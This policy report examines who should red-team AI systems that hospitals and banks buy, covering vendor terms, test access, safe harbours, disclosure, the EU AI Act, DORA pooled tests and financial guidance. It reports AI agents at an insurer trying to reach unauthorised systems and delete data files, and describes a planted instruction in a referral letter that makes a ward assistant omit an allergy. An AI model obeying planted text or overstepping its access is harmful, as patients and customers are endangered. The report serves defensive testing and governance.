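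Even a permitted test can trigger a vendor's automated monitoring. When Google Cloud's filters flag a prompt, the company may store it for up to 90 days, have employees read it and ask the customer to explain it. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this by default. For some newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers that want to use Claude Fable 5 have to let Anthropic see them. This is another reason to test with fictional patients. Microsoft warns that it may interrupt even a valid test, and advises customers to keep the written authorisation at hand.

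A suspension can do much more damage to a customer than to a researcher. If the bank tests through the account that runs its live chatbot, a suspension takes the chatbot offline. Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded them in May, disclaim liability for any losses from a suspension. The bank could use a separate test account. Because Anthropic bans using several accounts to avoid detection, the bank should tell the vendor which account it will use, when and for what.

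### What each level of access can reveal

Testers who have permission may still not see enough to understand a failure. For example, a ward's AI assistant might give the adult dose when a nurse asks about a child, and the testers might not be able to tell why.

The pharmacists can see the wrong dose through the ordinary interface and count how often it appears, but they can only guess at the cause. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with refusals. A tester outside the vendor can't tell whether a filter stopped the input, the model declined to answer or the interface cut the response. A hospital might therefore attribute refusals to the model when they come entirely from a filter, and be surprised when they change after the vendor replaces the filter.

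With a test copy, the pharmacists can also take away the adult protocol, plant a hostile letter or let the assistant send a draft order, all without risk to a patient. The vendor should not change the copy during the test. Longpre and colleagues say researchers often need a model that doesn't change while they study it, since otherwise Monday's and Friday's results may differ for reasons unrelated to what they tried.

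Logs of intermediate steps would show which protocol the assistant retrieved and whether it opened another patient's record. Several tests in the Singapore pilot lacked these logs.

The last level is the vendor's system instructions. The pharmacists might find an instruction there to assume the patient is an adult unless the user gives an age. That would explain the error and suggest other questions the assistant is likely to get wrong, such as one about a premature baby that mentions only weight. They would still have to test those questions, because models don't always follow their instructions.

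Longpre and colleagues also want researchers to have access to a model's internal calculations and to versions from before its safety training, but a hospital can usually find a wrong dose without either.

### Following one finding

In one example, a hidden line in a referral letter makes the AI ward assistant leave out a penicillin allergy. The hospital's testers reproduce the failure in 8 of 20 runs and need to know who can fix it.

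| Possible fault | How to check | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys instructions in documents | With permission, give the same letter to the model outside the application | The model's developer, by further training |
| The application turns invisible text into ordinary text | Compare the letter with the logged text that the model received | The application's vendor, by removing hidden text or copying allergies straight from the record |
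| The hospital lets outside letters into the searched folder unchecked | Ask the clerks how letters get there | The hospital, by checking letters or keeping them out |

All three faults may be present at once. The hospital can act the same day by excluding outside letters from the folder, though doctors then lose a useful source. Fixing the application would protect every hospital that buys it. Better training could protect users of other products too, but it would probably take longest, and newer models still follow some planted instructions.

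Because responsibility is divided, a report can also easily get lost. The hospital has a contract with the application's vendor, which may have to persuade the model's developer that the problem is real. The vendor and the developer can each reply that someone else is at fault.

Developers also have separate channels for different flaws. Under its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic offers rewards for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are "out of scope", and Anthropic asks people to email those with enough detail to reproduce them. The missing allergy involves a planted instruction and a dangerously incomplete answer, so it should be reported by email. If the planted instruction had made the application send out patient records, the hospital might reasonably report it through both channels.

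Other hospitals may never hear of the finding. Microsoft's April 2025 rules require people who report a valid vulnerability to tell nobody else until the company says it has fixed the flaw, and they set no deadline for the fix. Anthropic asks people who report security flaws to wait for its written confirmation before they disclose anything, though it promises that it "will never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws in other companies' services. It also promises to keep the person who reported the flaw informed, but does not promise to warn other customers.

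The customer's contract may add a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's May 2025 contract exempts information that a customer develops without using OpenAI's confidential information. A failure that a nurse noticed in the chat window might be exempt, but one that testers found by reading confidential system instructions probably wouldn't be. The hospital may prefer not to disclose a failure anyway, because publicity could attract attackers, lawsuits or awkward questions about earlier patients.

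### Safe harbours and shared reports

Outside researchers face many of the same terms but have no contract to negotiate. Longpre and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. The group bases its broader account of researchers' fears on informal discussions among colleagues, and acknowledges that this leaves out people the terms had deterred altogether.

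"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. The promise wouldn't protect anyone from criminal law, and producing certain images can be a crime even in a test.

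A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore the accounts of researchers who acted in good faith.

One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not what they called themselves, so a fraudster who exploited a flaw would get none. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the testing, but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a vendor that sees an attack in progress has to decide at once whether to stop it. Approval in advance would help, and it should be easier for a paying customer, whose identity the vendor already knows.

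*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a wider group that included security and legal specialists, covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It recommends standard flaw reports with rules for testers, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security flaws and include a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. It notes that many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. With this infrastructure, a report on the referral letter could reach the application's vendor, rival model developers and other hospitals. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* similarly argues that developers should tell each other about significant risks and remedies, so that developers and deployers can act on them.

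Companies have adopted parts of the legal proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though its usage policy still bars unsolicited safety testing. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (2026) refer to a legal safe harbour for people in its bounty programme. Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith security research, but in May 2026 it still reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised that wording.

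In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, launched a safe harbour that its clients can adopt for AI research. Adopters agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, waive conflicting terms and take no legal action. The US Justice Department had already said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

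A hospital could adopt HackerOne's framework and invite researchers to attack the ward assistant, but it could only promise not to take action against them itself. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* has adopters acknowledge that they are "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems", so the researchers would still need permission from whoever owns the model.

### Why vendors set limits

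Vendors have good reasons for some of these rules, since a pharmacist testing whether the assistant will reveal a lethal dose may type the same words as someone who wants to poison a relative. But Longpre and colleagues argue that strict terms discourage honest testers more than malicious ones, and leave flaws for malicious users to find. Vendors can also check who is asking, and Anthropic already adjusts its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

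Microsoft limits customer testing mainly because customers share its infrastructure, so a careless test could expose or disrupt another customer's data. The usual safeguard is for testers to use test accounts and stop once they have proven a flaw. This seems fair to ask of a hospital, which would expect the same care from other customers.

Trade secrets justify a narrower set of limits. A vendor can protect its model and still permit useful attacks. Microsoft, for example, bans extracting a model's weights or training data but encourages attempts to get past the model's instructions. System instructions and logs are harder to share because a rival may learn from them how the application works. A vendor could let the hospital's testers read them under a confidentiality agreement that still lets the hospital report risks to patient safety.

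### What to put in the contract

A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The contract should settle at least these points:

- **The right to test.** The contract should name the permitted attacks, including jailbreaks and planted instructions, and cover testers whom the customer hires. The application's vendor should confirm that the model's developer and any cloud provider agree, and that an approved test won't lead to suspension of the live service.
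- **Access.** The customer needs a test copy that matches the live system, logs of intermediate steps and, if possible, the vendor's instructions.
- **Notice of model changes.** OpenAI's May 2025 contract promised notice only of updates that materially reduced functionality. A new model that was better on average but worse at children's doses might not qualify. The hospital should ask for notice of any change to the model, instructions or filters, with enough time to rerun its tests.
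- **Deadlines for fixes.** The same contract made no promise "that defects will be corrected". No vendor can honestly promise a model that resists every injection, but it could agree to switch off a dangerous function within two days and deliver a lasting repair within 30. The contract should also say who decides how severe a flaw is.
- **Freedom to share findings.** The customer should be free to warn its regulator and other users of the product immediately if people are in danger, and to publish after a fixed period, such as the 90 days common in security research.

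A small clinic is unlikely to get all of this from a large model developer. It may do better with the application's vendor, which has fewer customers and so more reason to keep each one, or by negotiating jointly with other clinics that use the same product. The clinics could also share the cost of testing it, as EU financial law lets firms pool some tests of a common supplier.

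## How law and supervisors divide the duty to test

A small clinic may fail to get testing rights in its contract with a large vendor, but lawmakers can set duties that apply whatever the contract says. So far they have put most of the duty to test on vendors and told customers mainly to supervise, monitor and report. Banks are a partial exception, especially in the EU.

### What the EU AI Act requires of vendors

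The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

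The ward assistant might count as a medical device, since it drafts medication orders. The bank's chatbot probably isn't high-risk as long as it only explains loans and updates contact details. If it isn't, the Act's rules on testing high-risk systems don't apply to it, however much money a fraudster could steal through it.

The high-risk duties haven't started yet. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Commission had proposed tying their start to the availability of technical standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as the think tank CERRE explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that set these dates, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New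 Rules*.

From then on, a vendor must test a high-risk system before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the vendor to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The vendor must also consider how much training its customers are likely to have and where they will probably use the system.

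The vendor must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as correct use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a vendor that sells an assistant only for summarising records should still expect a nurse to ask the assistant for a drug dose.

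Article 9 also limits the vendor's duty to risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving customers adequate technical information. For example, the vendor could show the date of the source beside each answer and warn customers to remove old files, but it can't check every hospital's folder for last year's dosing protocol. Its duty therefore weakens at about the point where generic test suites stop being informative.

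Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand deliberate attacks by outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause errors. The article leaves the method to the vendor. A vendor would struggle to show that a system withstands attacks without attacking it, but could argue that a standard test suite is enough.

The EU AI Act explicitly requires "adversarial testing" only for the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, the developer must evaluate such a model and document its adversarial tests. The tests are meant to find very large-scale risks, such as help with chemical weapons. A developer could fully meet this duty without testing the model on drug doses for children.

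Recent frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois likewise bind the developers of the largest models, not the hospitals and banks that buy from them.

### What the Act requires of customers

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of customers. A customer with a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the vendor's instructions;
- assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it;
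- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor and then to the authorities.

No article of the Act requires a customer to red-team a system it has bought, and Article 26 does not require the customer to test the system at all. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms, including banks that score borrowers, to assess before first use how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, but they can do this on paper.

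Some of the duties are hard to meet without testing, though. The Act defines input data as whatever a system receives or acquires and bases its output on. That seems to include the protocols the ward assistant searches, so an outdated one could put the hospital in breach. A nurse also can't oversee the assistant competently without knowing what its mistakes look like, and a week of tests by pharmacists would be a good way to find out.

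Article 26 may also discourage testing. If a customer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a serious risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. If a hospital's pharmacists show after launch that an ordinary question about a child often produces an adult dose, the hospital might have to switch the assistant off. A hospital that never asked the question would have nothing to report. A manager who wants a smooth launch might therefore put off testing, even though a harmed patient could still sue and ask why nobody had tried such an obvious question.

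A bank can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so a European bank's financial supervisor largely determines what it has to monitor.

### When a customer takes on the vendor's duties

A customer can become the provider of a high-risk system under the law, and must then do the testing that Article 9 requires. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen, and a hospital or bank could do any of them by accident.

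| What the customer does | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A hospital puts its logo on a bought triage tool | It becomes the provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | A hospital retrains the triage tool on its own patients in a way the vendor hadn't planned for | It becomes the provider if the change affects compliance with the Act or alters the tool's purpose |
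| Gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose | A bank has its general chatbot judge who is creditworthy | It becomes the provider |
| Makes a change the vendor planned for | A hospital adds new protocols to the folder the assistant searches | It probably remains a customer |

The law distinguishes modifications by whether the vendor foresaw them when it first assessed the system. A customer can't tell this from the size of the change, so it needs the vendor's assessment or at least a list of permitted changes. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the supply chain.

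A customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, training it further on its own examples, does not always become the provider of a new model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a hospital would use. According to Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who must make sure that a model with smaller changes still complies.

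Under the 2026 amendment, when a customer becomes a provider, the original vendor must give it adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access, including for testing. Some of this would have helped testers in the Singapore pilot. But a vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and vendors of general chatbots have a strong incentive to include that in their terms.

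An ordinary customer doesn't get these rights. It receives instructions for use, which must describe the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks, but Article 25 gives it no test access. So a hospital that retrains its triage tool may be entitled to the vendor's list of known failures, while a hospital that uses the same tool unchanged on similar patients has to negotiate for the list.

### US and international guidance for banks

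American bank supervisors have long expected banks to check models they buy. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies renewed that expectation on 17 April 2026 in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced a 2011 version. The guidance describes validation of vendor products, by the bank or by outsiders, as an important part of managing models. Banks generally validate a model before first use. If they need it sooner, they should limit its use or watch it more closely until it is validated. A bank that customises a vendor's model should also evaluate the adjustments.

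The guidance has little force, though it reads like a duty to test. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or unsafe banking.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that buys a chatbot able to change customers' phone numbers therefore gets only a footnote with the instruction to rely on its own risk management, compared with several pages of advice for a statistical model that predicts defaults. The agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers still limits the bank's discretion, since it covers any technology and leaves the bank responsible for work it hands to others, but it includes nothing specific on how to attack a chatbot.

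The most detailed expectations for generative AI come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. On 15 October 2026 it published 12 voluntary practices for financial firms. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version expanded on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

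The FSB's June consultation draft describes several forms of red teaming, including assigning staff to try to "break" an AI system after launch, having people try to push a chatbot or agent beyond its limits, and attacking systems with prompt injections. It recommends testing how agents deal with other agents, both before and after launch. Where a system has no single correct answer, firms may bring in subject-matter experts to judge it. The testers should be independent of the people who built the system.

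The draft also acknowledges that banks may not know enough about the models they use. Vendors' summaries of their models usually aren't written for finance, and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems. If a bank can't get enough information, it should compensate, for instance by testing more before launch, restricting the system to minor tasks or adding human review. The FSB calls such measures "sub-optimal", and says that a bank may have to turn the product down if they aren't enough. The bank remains accountable for the results even though it didn't build the system.

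The less a vendor discloses, the more its customers have to test. This makes sense for a single bank, which can't force the vendor to disclose more, but across the market it rewards secretive vendors by shifting testing costs to their customers. A bank can push back by adding the cost of the extra testing to the price when it compares products.

In the final report, DIGIT describes a large life insurer where testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and where one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT doesn't mention whether the insurer bought or built the agents, so the case shows the value of testing inside a financial firm but not necessarily of testing a vendor's product.

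The FSB's practices are voluntary. The same law firm, Orrick (2026), points out in another note that the draft was not meant to set an international standard or to address the risks of frontier models. In its July response, GFMA (2026), a lobby group for large financial firms, asked that nobody turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. Yet Skadden, a law firm that advises such companies, expects the practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so a bank that has never run adversarial tests on its own chatbot may at some point have to explain why.

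Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also guides firms through examples. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects good practice and areas for improvement from its supervisory work and from programmes in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. Using examples allows a small lender to do less than a global bank, but makes it harder for either to know how much testing is enough.

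### Pooled testing of shared suppliers

The EU has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest firms must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA doesn't single out AI, but if a bank relies on an AI application to approve payments, the yearly tests must cover that application, whoever built it. This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring customers to test AI they have bought.

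Large or otherwise important firms must also hire or assemble a team to attack their live systems, usually every three years. The testers study which criminals or states might target the firm and copy their methods, much as Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to do. These tests often have to include suppliers. If thirty banks rented the same service and each attacked it separately, they would multiply the risk to its other customers, which Microsoft's testing rules are meant to limit.

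DORA therefore allows a pooled test, which works roughly like this:

1. A bank and its supplier agree in writing that a separate test could harm the supplier's other customers or the confidentiality of their data.
2. The supplier hires an outside tester.
3. Several banks that use the service join, and one of them directs the test.
4. The test covers the services that support the banks' critical or important functions.
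5. The result counts as a test by each participating bank, and each remains fully responsible for meeting its own duties.

Under this arrangement, the supplier faces one test attack instead of thirty, and even a bank with little bargaining power gets a serious test of a supplier that might otherwise have ignored it. The supplier pays the tester and knows the system best, but it can't simply choose the easy targets because a bank directs the work.

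Pooled tests of this kind were designed for ordinary cyberattacks. In its draft, the FSB sees some potential for adding AI scenarios to them, but wants more work first on the ethical, legal and practical problems. One practical problem is that these tests run on live systems, so if a tester plants an instruction in a payment reference, a real customer might ring the fake fraud hotline. Another is that a pooled test, like a shared test suite, would probably miss faults specific to one bank, such as an outdated fee schedule.

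### Guidance for hospitals

For AI, hospitals have no equivalent of DORA's yearly tests. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028, and the Commission may narrow them before then. The 2026 amendment lets it limit requirements that overlap with existing product law, if that law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which requirements to limit.

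England divides the duty more clearly, in two safety standards for health software that predate chatbots. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify how its product could harm patients and document how it has reduced the risk. DCB0160 requires the health organisation to do the same for the product in its own setting before going live. A suitably trained clinician must oversee the work on each side. Both standards require an analysis of hazards and evidence that the safeguards work, but they don't specifically require adversarial testing.

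For the ward assistant, the manufacturer's file might list "wrong dose for a child" as a hazard, with an on-screen warning as the safeguard. The hospital would then have to consider whether nurses on a night shift read the warning. A pharmacist could test that in an afternoon, and the result would belong in the hospital's file.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates only some clinical software as medical devices, so a hospital may buy a tool that no regulator has reviewed. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with an industry coalition encouraging hospitals to monitor their AI tools and assess risks and bias. Researchers at Michigan Medicine checked the Epic Sepsis Model on their own initiative, and their experience suggests why local checks are worthwhile. A hospital without a research department could have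 kept using the model's alerts without learning how many cases it missed.

### Who ought to have the duty

Legal scholars often favour placing a duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For many AI failures this is the vendor, which knows how the system works, can read logs and instructions that customers have to ask for, and can fix a fault for all customers.

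A vendor's tests also benefit many customers. Suppose 200 clinics use the same assistant, and an $8,000 test would find a flaw that costs each clinic an average of $500 a year. Finding the flaw is worth $100,000 a year to the clinics together, but no single clinic would spend $8,000 to save $500 a year, and if each waits for another to pay, nobody runs the test. A vendor that had to bear the cost of the harm would have a clear financial reason to run it.

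A vendor can't test for conditions it can't observe, and it may define failure in a way that makes its product look better than it is, as Epic's first figures for its sepsis model showed. Even the improved version needed local checks. A law making Epic solely responsible for testing would have given hospitals a better product, but perhaps also the false impression that they could use it without checking it themselves.

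The case for making the customer responsible for testing is that the hospital chose the folder, set the permissions and decided how many nurses would be on duty. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because it already owes its patients competent care. More generally, the Federal Reserve's guidance says that a similar model can present different risks at different banks.

However, it can be unfair to make customers responsible for testing systems they don't control. A hospital can't retrain a model that follows instructions hidden in referral letters, and its vendor's terms may forbid testing for the flaw. A legal duty to test would also be hardest on the organisations with the least expertise. A two-doctor clinic required to red-team its software would probably buy the cheapest certificate available to show an inspector, and learn nothing new about its assistant.

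Shared testing could help such a clinic. Suppose again that 200 clinics use the assistant and that a thorough test takes 80 hours, including 60 on questions that matter to every clinic. Testing separately would take 16,000 hours. If the clinics did the common part once and the local part separately, they would need 4,060 hours (60 + 200 × 20), about a quarter as many. A shared body could also hire specialists whom no single clinic could afford, and it could warn all 200 clinics when one of them found a problem.

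The saving depends on the clinics doing the remaining 20 hours of testing. Once a respected body has approved the assistant, a busy manager may see no need for them, and then problems that the common test missed could go unnoticed in every clinic. DORA lets banks share a test, but each bank remains responsible for its own systems. That is probably the right principle for hospitals too, although a supervisor would have to check that each hospital does its own part of the testing.

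These arguments mostly concern different parts of the system, so they conflict less than they seem to. It makes sense for each party to test what it can fix, and for the vendor to give customers enough access to test the rest. Current law divides the testing roughly this way but is weaker on access. The AI Act provides for test access only for customers that have taken over the vendor's duties, so other customers depend on their contracts.

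The table shows how this works out in the EU, layer by layer, once the duties for high-risk systems begin.

| Layer | Who can test it | Who can fix it | Who is legally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer; others through the interface, if the terms allow | Its developer | The developer for systemic risks; the application's vendor for the effect on a high-risk application |
| Application as sold | The vendor; the customer, with a test copy | The vendor | The vendor, if the application is high-risk |
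| Tools and permissions | The customer, ideally with the vendor's logs | Whoever controls the tool | The vendor for what it supplied; the customer for what it added |
| Customer's documents and data | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Customer's own modifications | The customer, with access from the vendor | The customer | The customer, which may become the provider |
| Staff procedures | The customer | The customer | The customer |
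| Service shared by several banks | The banks together, in a pooled test | The supplier | Each bank, to its own supervisor |
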